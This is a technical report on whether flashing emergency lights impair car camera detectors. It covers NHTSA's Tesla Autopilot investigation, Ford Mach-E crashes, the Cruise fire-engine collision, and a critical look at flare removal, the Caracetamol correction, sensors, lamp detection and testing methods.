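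The Wall Street Journal obtained video and data from one crash on the list, in Montgomery County, Texas, in February 2021. According to the newspaper, the car had warned its driver 150 times during the trip and detected the stopped police vehicle only about 2.5 seconds before impact. If that timing is right, the problem began before the braking decision, because the software had no obstacle to respond to until then. The timing doesn't explain why detection was late. An investigator would need the detector's score in every earlier frame to see whether it was steadily low or rose and fell with the lights.

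The earliest crash, in Culver City, California, in January 2018, happened in daylight. A Tesla Model S ran into the back of a parked fire engine, and the NTSB found that the driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot, according to Babst Calland's *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot*. Emergency lights barely affected the detectors in daylight in the PaniCar tests, so they probably didn't cause that crash.

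NHTSA mentions flares and an illuminated arrow board at the scenes, as well as the lights of emergency vehicles. Even if an investigator could show that glare had hidden a vehicle, the glare might have come from one of these other sources.

### What NHTSA concluded

Fortune (2022) reported that, besides crashes at emergency scenes, NHTSA was looking into crashes with similar patterns that involved no emergency vehicles or trucks with warning signs. By the time the agency closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot use was initially alleged.

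The agency set aside 489 of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the data were insufficient. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path | 211 |
| Car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 |
| Driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |

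The first group includes the crashes at emergency scenes and a 2023 crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in which a Model Y hit the side of a turning lorry. Of all 211 crashes, 13 were fatal, and 14 people died.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives details for the 143 frontal crashes on Autopilot between January 2018 and August 2022. Even if all sixteen emergency-scene crashes are among them, they make up only about 11 per cent, so most of the frontal crashes happened elsewhere. NHTSA doesn't report how many of the others involved a stationary vehicle, so these figures can't be used to compare emergency scenes with other crashes into stationary vehicles.

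For 109 of the 143, the agency could measure how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view:

| Time in view before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, or just over half. In 82 per cent of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

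NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with an Autopilot that let them do too little. For instance, the car resisted manual steering and turned off automatic steering when a driver corrected it. The systems NHTSA tested from other carmakers let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed. On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered every model with any version of Autopilot, about two million cars. The remedy was meant to make driver warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which mode was on. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another to check whether the remedy worked.

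This conclusion neither supports nor rules out an effect of lights. NHTSA could find a defect in driver engagement without determining why the cars had failed to brake, because a Level 2 system is expected to miss some hazards and the driver is responsible for catching them. The finding still matters in practice, because an attentive driver could have avoided many of these crashes or made them less severe, whatever had gone wrong in the camera or the software.

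The visibility times describe when a person could have seen the hazard. A camera may need to be closer before the vehicle fills enough pixels, so eight seconds of visibility for a driver doesn't mean the detector should have had a high score for all eight.

### Tesla's update for emergency lights

In late September 2021, about six weeks after the investigation opened, Tesla sent some of its cars a software update called the "Emergency Light Detection Update". According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021), the update's stated purpose was to detect flashing emergency lights in low light and respond by alerting the driver and changing the car's speed while Autopilot was on.

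In its letter of October 12, NHTSA (2021) reminded Tesla that a manufacturer must start a recall when it finds a safety defect. The agency asked which events had prompted the update. The Drive's *Feds Order Tesla to Justify OTA Updates Instead of Recalling Cars* reported that it also asked how the cars in the crashes under investigation would have behaved with the update installed.

That last request was a good one because it concerned whether a single change would have altered the outcome. But NHTSA's later summaries of the investigation don't include Tesla's answer, and a yes wouldn't have established the cause. The update treats flashing lights as a sign of danger, so a car could slow down for them without its object detector getting better at finding the vehicle underneath. The update might therefore have prevented a crash even if the lights hadn't interfered with the camera.

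The timing of the update suggests that Tesla thought it worth improving how its cars handle emergency scenes in the dark, but the update isn't an admission that lights had caused the crashes. One crash on NHTSA's list happened after its release, in January 2022 in Desert Center, California, but the agency doesn't say whether that car had received the update.

### Two crashes without an emergency vehicle

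The two Ford crashes are a useful comparison because the cars failed in much the same way with no emergency lights present.

On February 24, 2024, a Mach-E travelling at 120 km/h in San Antonio hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of a lit motorway, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight, and the Mach-E's driver could have seen the Honda from about 400 metres away, or 12 seconds before impact, but neither he nor the car braked.

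In Philadelphia, eight days later, another Mach-E hit a Hyundai Elantra at 117 km/h in a 72 km/h zone. The Elantra's driver had apparently stopped to help with a disabled Toyota Prius, and both of those drivers died. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone. These are the readings from her car:

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle detected ahead | Confidence, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
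| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving vehicle, 71 metres ahead | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | 0 |
| 0.4 | Stationary vehicle, 15 metres ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 | Stationary vehicle, 8 metres ahead | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably another car that had just swerved round the Elantra. The Elantra appears only in the last two rows, and the confidence level for its detection stayed at 0, below the 5 required for automatic braking. The camera never registered a threat, so the NTSB concluded that the late detection most likely came from radar. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. Hard braking starting 0.4 seconds before impact would have reduced the speed by only about 10 km/h.

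If the Elantra had been a police car with its lights flashing, this sequence would have looked like strong evidence for the PaniCar effect. A late, low-confidence detection therefore isn't enough to implicate emergency lights. An investigator needs to find a confidence score that rises and falls in time with the flashing.

Ford's representatives gave investigators a more general explanation, saying they wouldn't expect current systems combining radar and camera to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at night and at high speed. The NTSB agreed that the two crashes were probably beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle. When the cars were built, the main American tests of automatic braking for a stopped vehicle went up to 40 km/h, and Europe's went up to 80 km/h. The Mach-E had done well in those tests.

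Ford had also designed the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph (105 km/h), it wouldn't slow for stationary vehicles that the sensors had never registered as moving. The limit was meant to avoid false braking for signs and bridges, and the owner's manual didn't mention it. Both Fords were going faster than 65 mph, so the cruise control wouldn't have slowed for a stopped fire engine even if the camera had detected it perfectly. An investigator should ask about design rules like this before looking for subtler faults in the images.

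The crashes happened without emergency lights, but hazard lights may have been flashing, so the comparison is imperfect. One of the Honda's hazard lamps was flashing when police arrived, and a passing driver in Philadelphia said the stopped car had its hazard lights on. Hazard lights are much weaker than a police car's roof lights and less likely to spread flare across the picture, but nobody has shown that they have no effect.

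NHTSA began an investigation of the openpilot driver assistance program in September 2026. The crashes under investigation can provide evidence about emergency lights only if the agency establishes what lighting each struck vehicle had. Any crash into an unlit vehicle would serve as a comparison, like the Ford crashes.

### Detecting a vehicle and understanding a scene

A car can also detect an emergency vehicle and still respond badly. On August 17, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise entered a San Francisco junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine responding to an emergency. According to Cruise, the taxi identified the fire engine almost as soon as it came into view and detected its siren. But the engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, which made its path hard to predict. The taxi braked too late to avoid it.

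Cruise attributed this crash to a failure of prediction. The company had an interest in that explanation, and outsiders would need the taxi's logs to confirm it. But the case differs from the Tesla crashes in nearly every way that matters here. The fire engine was moving, it came from the side, and the taxi carried lidar and radar as well as cameras. Counting it among crashes in which emergency lights hid a vehicle from a camera would be a mistake.

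NHTSA's July 2026 letter on driverless cars at emergency scenes raises the same distinction between failing to detect a vehicle and failing to respond correctly. A driverless car might detect every vehicle at a fire and still stop where the next engine needs to park, or fail to follow an officer's hand signal. Better images won't solve either problem. An investigator can tell the two kinds of failure apart by checking whether the software had a stable track on the emergency vehicle. If it did, the fault lies in predicting what would happen or deciding what to do. Otherwise, the lights are worth examining.

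### What each explanation predicts

Five explanations compete in most of these crashes, and each predicts something that an investigator could check.

| Explanation | What should be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency lights | The score falls in time with the flashes and recovers with the lights off | The score is steadily low, or the car also fails with the lights off |
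| Stationary target | The camera or radar registers the vehicle, but the software discounts it, especially at high speed | The car brakes reliably for an ordinary parked car at that speed |
| Unusual shape | The score is low in daylight and with the lights off | The detector scores the same vehicle highly with its lights off |
| Darkness | The score is low at night with the lights off but high by day | The crash happened in daylight |
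| Inattentive driver | The driver doesn't brake or steer although the hazard is in view | The driver reacted early, or had no time to react |

Driver inattention is the explanation best supported by the public record. NHTSA found it across hundreds of crashes, and the NTSB documented it in both Ford crashes. But it explains only the driver's part in the failure.

The best-documented explanation for the car's part in such a crash is that the target was stationary. Every vehicle struck in the sixteen Tesla crashes was standing still, and every crash happened on a highway. Ford has confirmed that its system ignored stationary targets at high speed or treated them as doubtful. That is a reason to investigate this explanation in the Tesla crashes, but it doesn't settle the question because Tesla's software may have worked differently.

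Darkness could explain most of the sixteen crashes, but not the ones that happened by day. Unusual vehicle shape is a plausible explanation for crashes into fire engines and trucks with crash cushions, but less so for crashes into the back of a police car. NHTSA published no test of either explanation.

The evidence that emergency lights disrupt vehicle detection comes from experiments. PaniCar is better evidence of that causal effect than anything in the crash files, but it didn't test the software in the cars that crashed. The lights may have contributed to the sixteen crashes, but nobody has properly tested whether they did.

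The explanations can also combine. In the invented fire-engine example, the scores fell below the threshold only when shape, darkness and flashing lights were all present, so no single factor was the cause. An investigator can ask, for each factor, whether the car would have stopped without it. In the Ford crashes, the cars might have stopped if they had been going slower.

### Why counting crashes isn't enough

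To turn the count of sixteen crashes into a rate, an investigator needs to know how often cars on Autopilot came up behind a stopped vehicle with emergency lights, and how often they came up behind one without. NHTSA's published analysis doesn't include these figures, which researchers call exposure.

In this example, with invented numbers, cars on Autopilot have hit 16 stopped vehicles with emergency lights and 32 without. Only the number of encounters changes from row to row.

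| Encounters, lights on | Encounters, no lights | Crashes per 100,000, lights on | Crashes per 100,000, no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 800,000 | 32 | 4 |
| 200,000 | 400,000 | 8 | 8 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 2 | 16 |

The 48 crashes could mean that emergency lights make a crash eight times as likely, make no difference, or prevent most crashes.

The crash counts are also incomplete. Tesla's cars mostly report crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and only 18 per cent of crashes reported to US police involve an airbag. Other makers know even less about their cars' crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 crash reports with NHTSA, about 85 per cent of the total, while Ford filed 35. The NTSB considers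 a gap that large a sign that crashes of other makers' cars are going unreported. The counts therefore can't be used to rank the systems.

Missing reports could also distort the comparison between vehicles with and without emergency lights. When a car hits a police car, the police know at once, and the crash often makes the news. A crash with an unlit van may never reach anyone who would ask whether Autopilot was on. The list of known crashes therefore probably overrepresents those involving emergency lights.

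Investigators can work around the missing exposure data by using human drivers as a comparison. They take all crashes into stopped vehicles on the same roads at the same hours and calculate the share that involved emergency lights, separately for cars on Autopilot and cars driven manually. If the shares were 30 per cent and 15 per cent, the odds that a crash involved emergency lights would be about 2.4 times as high on Autopilot. The method assumes that both groups pass stopped vehicles with and without emergency lights in the same proportions.

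But a ratio of 2.4 wouldn't prove that the lights disrupt the camera. Emergency lights warn people who are watching the road, so manual drivers should hit fewer lit vehicles than unlit ones. Drivers who stop paying attention because Autopilot is on lose some of that benefit, which would raise the ratio even if the lights had no effect on the detector. To separate the effect of inattention from any effect on the detector, investigators would need frame-by-frame logs from the cars or repeated approaches with the lights off and on.

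## Correcting the weakness and checking the correction

Developers can intervene at almost every stage between the flashing light and the car's braking. A better sensor preserves detail that software can't recover once it is lost, while radar or a radio message can reveal the emergency vehicle even when the camera's image is useless. No published study appears to compare these remedies on the same emergency vehicle. The evidence for each comes from different tests, and manufacturers supplied some of it.

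### Better sensors

A sensor's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the dimmest light it can record in one picture. Manufacturers give it in decibels, where 100 dB means a ratio of 100,000 to 1 and every further 20 dB multiplies the ratio by ten. According to *ISETHDR* (2024), which describes software for simulating night driving scenes, light sources at night can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark areas near them, and most sensors can't capture that range in a single exposure.

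Some newer car sensors can capture a wide range of brightness in a single exposure, at least by their maker's figures. eeNews Europe's *Omnivision expands automotive TheiaCel tech with 5MP sensor* lists one with a dynamic range of over 110 dB in a single exposure and about 140 dB in total. Mitra (2026), in *HDR image sensors integrate with autonomous platforms*, reports that Nvidia's Hyperion platform for automated cars now supports two other Omnivision sensors.

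For flashing lamps, a sensor's single-exposure dynamic range matters more than its total. The 5-megapixel sensor gets its last 30 dB from an additional, very short exposure, and the lamp may have changed between exposures. Domeke and colleagues exploited this kind of mismatch in their attack, and they don't expect the attack to transfer directly to sensors that capture the whole range at once.

For cameras that merge several exposures, the researchers tried discarding any exposure that didn't fit the others. In 756 simulated night scenes, their program found the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The typical brightness error fell from 60 to 13 per cent. But the prototype added 109 milliseconds per picture, a delay of almost four frames at 36 frames a second. The researchers also corrupted only the longest of three exposures, and they warn that harmless sudden changes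 in light, which include the flashes of an ordinary strobe, could trigger the filter.

LED flicker reduction is a separate feature. TIER IV, which sells cameras for automated driving, explains in *What is the LED Flicker Mitigation (LFM)?* that the sensor exposes each frame for longer than the LED's switching cycle, which is 11 milliseconds at 90 hertz, so every frame catches some light. Such long exposures can saturate ordinary pixels. AutoVision News' *Low-Light Performance, LFM & Small Size*, an article sponsored by Omnivision, describes one way around this, which is to give each pixel a small capacitor that stores the charge it would otherwise lose when full.

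*SoK*, a 2024 review of security in car-camera image processing, reports that many car sensors already reduce flicker. But the feature exists mainly to stop LED traffic lights from vanishing in the image, and it can't smooth out a visible flash. Averaging a lamp that flashes 1.3 times a second would take an exposure of 0.77 seconds, which is far too long for a moving car. At 36 frames a second, an 11-millisecond exposure also misses a one-millisecond strobe flash 56 per cent of the time.

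Flicker reduction could even make the PaniCar effect worse, because longer exposures widened the range of scores in the PaniCar shutter test. That test used a phone camera, whose pixels may saturate sooner than those of a car sensor. If flicker reduction can be switched off, a tester should film the same vehicle with and without it.

Avoiding saturation helps detectors. In *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025) studied sensors whose pixels reset to zero each time they fill up. If a pixel holds 256 levels and the true value is 600, it records 88, and software recovers the true value by working out that the pixel reset twice. The detector YOLOv10 did about as well on the reconstructed images as on high dynamic range ones, and far better than on saturated ones.

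No sensor can undo flare, though, because the stray light adds noise. A sensor counts light as electrons, and the count varies randomly by about its square root. Suppose a car door produces 300 electrons and the window 200. The difference of 100 is easily visible against noise of about 17. If flare adds 40,000 electrons to both, the difference is still 100 but the noise is about 200, so the edge is lost at any single pixel, even on a sensor that never saturates. Averaging along the edge reduces the noise and recovers some of the lost detail. Keeping the lens and windscreen clean reduces the flare itself and costs almost nothing.

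### Removing flare with software

Feldman and colleagues ran four existing flare-removal methods on their YouTube videos of emergency vehicles, then ran two detectors on the cleaned frames. They timed the methods separately on two Nvidia graphics cards.

| Flare removal | Faster R-CNN, average score | YOLOv3, average score | Time on RTX 3090 | Time on RTX 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.50 | – | – |
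| HTNN | 0.59 | 0.49 | 19 ms | 12 ms |
| Flare7K | 0.57 | 0.30 | 70 ms | 41 ms |
| Flare7K++ | 0.57 | 0.51 | 70 ms | 40 ms |
| ILFR | 0.44 | 0.50 | 167 ms | 103 ms |

Every method lowered Faster R-CNN's average, and the only gain for YOLOv3 was 0.01. YOLOv3 averaged 0.30 with Flare7K and 0.51 with Flare7K++. This gap looks odd because the two methods differ only in the 962 recorded flares that Flare7K++ adds to the training data, and they gave Faster R-CNN the same average. One of the YOLOv3 runs may contain a mistake.

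In the timing test, the methods also shrank each frame from 1280 by 720 pixels to 512 by 512, leaving 28 per cent of the pixels. If they did the same in the detection test, the loss of detail may have lowered the scores, regardless of how well they removed the flare.

Feldman and colleagues consider a delay of more than 40 milliseconds too long for driving, although a car at 110 km/h covers only 1.2 metres in that time. The greater difficulty is processing frames as fast as they arrive. At 36 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 28 milliseconds, so a program that takes 70 milliseconds per frame can process only two frames in five unless several copies run side by side.

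Other researchers report better results. *DFDNet* (2025) claims that its flare-removal network significantly improves night-time detection with YOLOv11, by revealing missed objects and eliminating false detections. *LightsOut* (2025) extends the picture beyond its edges to reconstruct light sources outside the frame, then removes the flare. It also reports better detection with YOLOv11. Both papers support these claims with example pictures, which can show that flare removal sometimes works but not how often.

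*LightsOut* reports failures when the whole picture is bright or when flare fills a large part of it. An emergency lamp a few metres from the camera can easily cause that much flare.

### Why a cleaner picture may not help

Researchers usually judge flare removal by how closely the result matches a clean picture. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / average squared error)

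This average covers the whole picture, but a car 30 metres away filled only 0.9 per cent of the frame in the PaniCar distance test. Suppose flare makes every pixel wrong by 20 levels, giving a PSNR of 22 dB. A program then reduces the error to 5 everywhere except on the car, where it smears the bodywork and raises the error to 40. The PSNR improves to 32 dB, even though the error has doubled on the car, the only part of the picture that matters for braking.

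The second problem is that detectors can react strongly to changes too small for people to notice. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, measured this with the Lipschitz constant, C, the smallest number for which the following holds for any two pictures x₁ and x₂:

change in output ≤ C × change between x₁ and x₂

They added artificial haze to photographs and estimated how strongly a restoration network and the detector YOLOv8 responded to small changes. The restoration network multiplied a change by between 1 and 3.5, and the detector multiplied it by nearly ten times as much. When one network feeds the other, the factors can multiply, so a change of 1 in the original might become 3 in the restored picture and 60 in the detector's output. Even after restoration, a slight change in haze shifted nearly half of the detector's internal features.

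The tenfold gap depends partly on units, because one network outputs pixels and the other outputs boxes and scores. But the mechanism could plausibly explain why scores keep fluctuating after flare removal. The flare differs in every frame of a flash, the program removes it slightly differently each time, and the detector amplifies what remains.

Zhao and colleagues trained the detector's early layers to restore the picture and find objects at the same time, so that the two tasks shared features. This improved detection in haze and low light, but they didn't test it with flashing lamps.

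*Beneath the Surface* (2024), a study of underwater cameras, reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. Enhancement made pictures look better but reduced detection accuracy overall. The researchers attributed the drop to blurred edges and added noise. Enhancement did help with some pictures. In one, the detector found a plant that the human labellers had apparently missed in the murky original, but this was scored as a false detection. Researchers testing flare removal can avoid this error by drawing the reference boxes around vehicles in frames filmed with the emergency lights off.

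### How Caracetamol works

Feldman and colleagues designed their own correction, Caracetamol, to run on existing cars with a single camera, which ruled out new hardware. Each frame goes through four steps:

1. A denoiser, a network that removes the effects of emergency lights, cleans the frame.
2. A retrained copy of the car's detector searches the cleaned frame.
3. The original detector searches the untouched frame, so that the system keeps everything it could already find.
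4. A combiner merges the two lists of detections.

The denoiser comes from a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to convert between two kinds of picture without paired examples of the same scene. The team trained it on about 1,000 BDD100K driving images without emergency lights and about 1,000 YouTube frames with them. One network learned to add the lights and the other to remove them. A picture that passes through both networks should come back nearly unchanged, which discourages them from altering the rest of the scene. But the denoiser never learns from a lights-off picture of the same vehicle, so where a flash has wiped out a car door, it can only fill in something plausible.

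To retrain the detector, the team made two sets of images by adding emergency lights to BDD100K's night scenes. For the first set, a short script drew a red or blue patch with a white patch over it, blurred both heavily, and placed them at random in the picture to imitate an attacker who puts a lamp in a tree or on the ground. For the second, the CycleGAN's other network added the lights. Both sets also contain BDD100K's unchanged daytime images.

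The next table shows the average confidence scores on the YouTube videos, using the script's version of the lights for retraining.

| Version | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Denoiser only | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Retraining only | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Denoiser and retraining | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

The denoiser on its own helped none of the three detectors. Retraining accounted for nearly all of Faster R-CNN's improvement, and adding the denoiser raised the average by another 0.01. Either change alone made little difference to YOLOv3, but together they produced a gain of 0.21, which the researchers don't explain. SSD got worse with either change alone and improved by only 0.07 with both.

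The more realistic-looking CycleGAN lights gave poorer results. With these lights and the denoiser, Faster R-CNN reached 0.77, but YOLOv3 scored 0.48 and SSD 0.41, both below the original detectors. The gain therefore depends heavily on the combination of methods, and a carmaker can't assume that the best combination for YOLOv3 would suit its own detector.

The paper's headline figures, an average gain of 0.20 and a range narrower by 0.33, exclude SSD. The average gain across all three detectors is 0.15. Feldman and colleagues claimed 0.21 for all three on the project page for the 2024 version.

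On the RTX 3090, the denoiser takes 5 milliseconds per frame, which raises the total processing time from 21 to 26 milliseconds for YOLOv3 and from 32 to 37 for Faster R-CNN. On the RTX 6000, it takes 4 milliseconds, and the totals are 20 milliseconds for YOLOv3 and 30 for Faster R-CNN. These totals allow between 27 and 50 frames per second, though a car's computer may be faster or slower than these graphics cards.

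These timings cover only the first two steps, and the original detector has to run as well. If one card runs the networks in turn, YOLOv3 adds 21 milliseconds on the RTX 3090. The total is then 47 milliseconds, or 21 frames a second, which is fewer than the Tesla camera records. With Faster R-CNN, the rate would be about 14 frames a second. A car with enough computing power could run both detectors at once and avoid the delay.

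### What the scores leave out

The average score can rise without the car detecting more vehicles at its own threshold. This table gives the share of YOLOv3's detections that scored above each value.

| Version | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51% | 42% | 33% | 24% |
| Retraining only | 89% | 38% | 1% | 0% |
| Denoiser and retraining | 100% | 94% | 63% | 7% |

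The correction looks perfect at a threshold of 0.5, but the original detector does better at 0.8. Retraining raised YOLOv3's low scores and also narrowed the spread of its scores, so the same threshold is not equally strict before and after retraining. The percentages are also based on detections rather than frames, and the researchers don't say how they treated frames in which the detector found nothing.

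The most serious gap is that Feldman and colleagues did not measure false detections. A detector that reported a car everywhere with a score of 0.99 would beat every version in both tables. The training made the risk of false detections worse, because the team stopped training when the average confidence score no longer improved. That rule favors higher confidence whether or not the detections are correct.

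The combiner can increase false alarms. The paper doesn't explain how the combiner merges the two detectors' lists, but keeping every detection from the original detector means keeping its mistakes too. If the original reports three false vehicles an hour and the retrained copy four, the combined system reports at least four and possibly seven. Running the original in parallel protects against new misses but not new false alarms. The published scores don't appear to include the combiner, since the tests cover only the detectors with and without the denoiser.

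There are also no results for pedestrians, cyclists or ordinary night driving. The script added a lamp to every night image, so the training data had no night images without emergency lights. Testing is needed to find out whether the retrained detector does worse on dark roads without them.

Even the rise in Faster R-CNN's score may have come from the driving images used in retraining rather than the synthetic lamps added to them. The original detector had learned from COCO's everyday photographs, so training on driving images would probably have improved its score on cars on roads without the lamps. To test this, the team needed a control, a copy of the detector retrained on the same images without the lamps.

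Finally, the YouTube collection supplied both the test videos and about 1,000 of the pictures used to train the CycleGAN. The researchers refer to a separate test set but don't say whether frames from the same video appear in both the training and test sets. If they do, the denoiser was trained on some of the vehicles in the test.

Retraining remains the most promising software remedy because it greatly improved one detector without slowing it down. Pairs of real images would make retraining easier to evaluate. *DarkDriving* (2026) provides a useful example, with 9,538 pairs of day and night images that show the same views of a closed test site. Filming the same site with emergency lights off and on would give developers real flashes to train on and clear images of what each flash hid.

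### Using several frames

Software can also make better use of the good frames between flashes. In the earlier example at 110 km/h, the detector lost the vehicle for a fifth of each flash cycle, or up to six frames in a row at 36 frames a second. A rule that requires 11 detections in a row has to start again after each gap, so it can take up to 0.75 seconds. Requiring 11 detections in the last 17 frames takes at most 17 frames, or 0.47 seconds, because no 17-frame window in this example contains more than six misses.

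The looser rule causes more false alarms. If a detector mistakes a road sign for a vehicle in half of all frames at random, the chance of 11 false detections in a row is 1 in 2,048, while the chance of at least 11 in 17 frames is about 1 in 6. A developer could limit the extra false alarms by applying the looser rule only when the camera also detects a flashing lamp.

### A separate detector for the lamps

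A flashing lamp is easy to notice even when it hides the vehicle beneath it, so a second detector can search for the lamp. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for blue lights, with cameras covering all directions. On the team's own test images, it achieved an F1 score of 92.1 per cent. F1 combines the share of lamps found with the share of detections that were correct, so it falls if either does.

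In road tests, the system detected emergency vehicles up to 70 metres away. Stopping from 110 km/h takes about 67 metres at the braking rate used earlier, so the car would have to start braking within a tenth of a second. That range is adequate in a city but not on a motorway, unless the car only needs to slow down. The system looks for blue lights, so it would need retraining for red or amber ones.

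A lamp detector has to search the whole frame, not just the areas around vehicles that have already been detected. *Detection of Active Emergency Vehicles using Per-Frame CNNs and Output Smoothing* (2022) explains that most earlier systems first detected a vehicle, then cropped the picture around it and checked whether it was an emergency vehicle. If the flash makes the vehicle detector miss the vehicle, such a system has nothing to crop. The 2022 system judges each frame separately and then smooths the results over time, so that the dark part of a flash doesn't cancel the alert.

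Detecting the lamp is a good reason to warn the driver and slow down, as Tesla's 2021 update was meant to do. It isn't enough to justify an emergency stop, because it doesn't show how far away the vehicle is or which lane it blocks.

Some systems also detect sirens by sound. *AVNet* combines sound and images, and still works if one of them is missing. Sound is useful for detecting a vehicle approaching from behind or around a corner. It helps less at a crash scene, where the parked vehicles may have their sirens off, or at night, when crews often drive with lights alone, according to Vacalebri-Lloret and colleagues.

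### Other sensors and digital alerts

Like radar, lidar emits its own signal, so emergency lights don't disturb it the way they disturb a camera. It also measures an object's height and outline, which helps it tell a parked fire engine from an overhead bridge. Thermal cameras record heat, so visible flashes should have little effect on them, but there seems to be no public test of one near emergency lights.

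A second sensor helps only if the software acts on its data. Domeke and colleagues point out that a car may keep relying on a camera whose images are corrupt, because the frames still arrive on time in the right format and nothing signals a fault. They left testing a complete car with several sensors to later research. A developer can make this failure less likely by giving the camera's data less weight when a lamp saturates much of the frame, and by letting lidar trigger the brakes on its own.

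Emergency vehicles could also broadcast their position and status by radio, and approaching cars would receive the message long before a camera could detect the vehicle. James (2021) reported a plan for one such system in *Embry-Riddle to develop emergency response vehicle alert system to improve ADAS safety*, but the plan isn't evidence that the alerts prevent crashes.

Alerts work only if both vehicles have the equipment, and a four-metre position error can make a fire engine appear to be in the wrong lane. Cars also need a way to check that a message is genuine. An alert therefore works best as an early reason to slow down and get the driver's attention, with the car using its own sensors to decide whether to stop.

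### Deliberate misuse

Someone could put flashing lamps beside a road to disturb passing cars. Feldman and colleagues consider both lamps that affect any passing car and lamps that a person switches on for a particular one. No real case appears to have been recorded. The person would not need to know anything about the software, since ordinary lamps bought online produced the effect in the team's tests.

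The researchers are too confident that Caracetamol is safe from more sophisticated attacks that use adversarial perturbations, which are changes calculated to mislead a network. They argue that nobody can apply these perturbations to emergency lights in the physical world, but a person who owns a lamp can control its light.

Published research also contradicts the general claim. Domeke and colleagues review earlier experiments in which timed light added stripes to camera pictures, made objects disappear or imitated traffic signals. They also used their own light source to corrupt pictures from several cameras, without access to the devices or knowledge of how the cameras merge exposures. Feldman and colleagues themselves cite attacks that used projected images, infrared light and lasers against driver assistance systems.

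None of this shows that Caracetamol would fail. Nobody has published an attack on it, and Domeke and colleagues measured damage to pictures, not missed vehicles. But the denoiser is also a neural network that an attacker could try to mislead, so developers should treat Caracetamol's resistance to crafted light as untested.

Pranksters can exploit any defence. If a car slows whenever it detects a flashing lamp, anyone with such a lamp can slow traffic. This is a nuisance, but slowing gradually and warning the driver is much safer than braking hard or driving on without a usable image.

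### A pass-fail test

Testing starts with the camera, and the engineering body IEEE (2025) has published standard test methods for the picture quality of car cameras. Image Engineering's *ieee 2020 standard testing*, from a company that sells test equipment, lists measures for flicker, flare, contrast, dynamic range and noise. According to the company's *Image Quality Factors*, the flicker measure gives the probability that the camera reproduces a lamp's brightness accurately. This is a stricter requirement than registering that the lamp is lit.

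Testing a correction with one lamp isn't enough. *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* (Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues, 2021) lists factors that affect flicker, including the lamp's frequency, intensity, colour spectrum, waveform and share of time lit, and the camera's exposure, sensitivity and readout timing. A good flicker result also doesn't show whether the vehicle will be detected, because a camera can reproduce a lamp perfectly and still spread flare across the vehicle.

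The tester needs at least three versions of the detector: the original, a control retrained on driving images without lamps, and the corrected one. If their detection rates at a crash scene were 60, 75 and 80 per cent, the driving images would account for 15 points of the gain and the synthetic lamps for only 5. If the correction has several parts, such as a denoiser and a combiner, the tester should also run the corrected detector with each part switched off.

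The versions need different thresholds, so the tester first runs each one on the same hours of road footage and sets its threshold so that all of them produce the same number of false vehicles per hour. Comparing misses is fair only after this step. For example, the original YOLOv3 had 51 per cent of its detections above 0.5. If the corrected version needed a threshold of 0.7 to match the original's false alarms, its share would be 63 per cent, a modest gain. At 0.8, its share would be 7 per cent, and the correction would have made detection much worse.

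The test must use vehicles, lamps and places that were not in any version's training data. The limits in this table are starting points that a manufacturer can tighten.

| Question | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Does it find the vehicle? | Parked emergency vehicles in the dark, lights off and on, every flash pattern | No gap in detection longer than 0.1 seconds on the approach |
| Does it invent vehicles? | The same roads with a flashing lamp but no vehicle | No more false vehicles per hour than the original |
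| Does it still find everything else? | Pedestrians, cyclists and cones near the lamp, plus ordinary day and night driving | No class more than 2 percentage points below the original |
| Do the synthetic lamps help? | The same films, using the control | Fewer missed frames than the control |
| Is it fast enough? | Every part running on the car's own computer | 99.9 per cent of frames finished before the next arrives |
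| Does the car stop? | Complete car approaching a soft replica with real emergency lamps | No collision in 59 runs |

At 110 km/h, a car travels about 3 metres during a gap of 0.1 seconds. A version that fails only this check might still be safe with a good tracker, but the manufacturer would have to prove it in the last test.

Small samples can make a bad correction look harmless. If a detector finds about 90 per cent of pedestrians, the tester needs roughly 1,700 pedestrians per version to distinguish a 2-point drop from chance, or fewer if both versions run on the same frames. Measuring false alarms requires long recordings, because thirty hours without one is still consistent with a true rate of one every ten hours.

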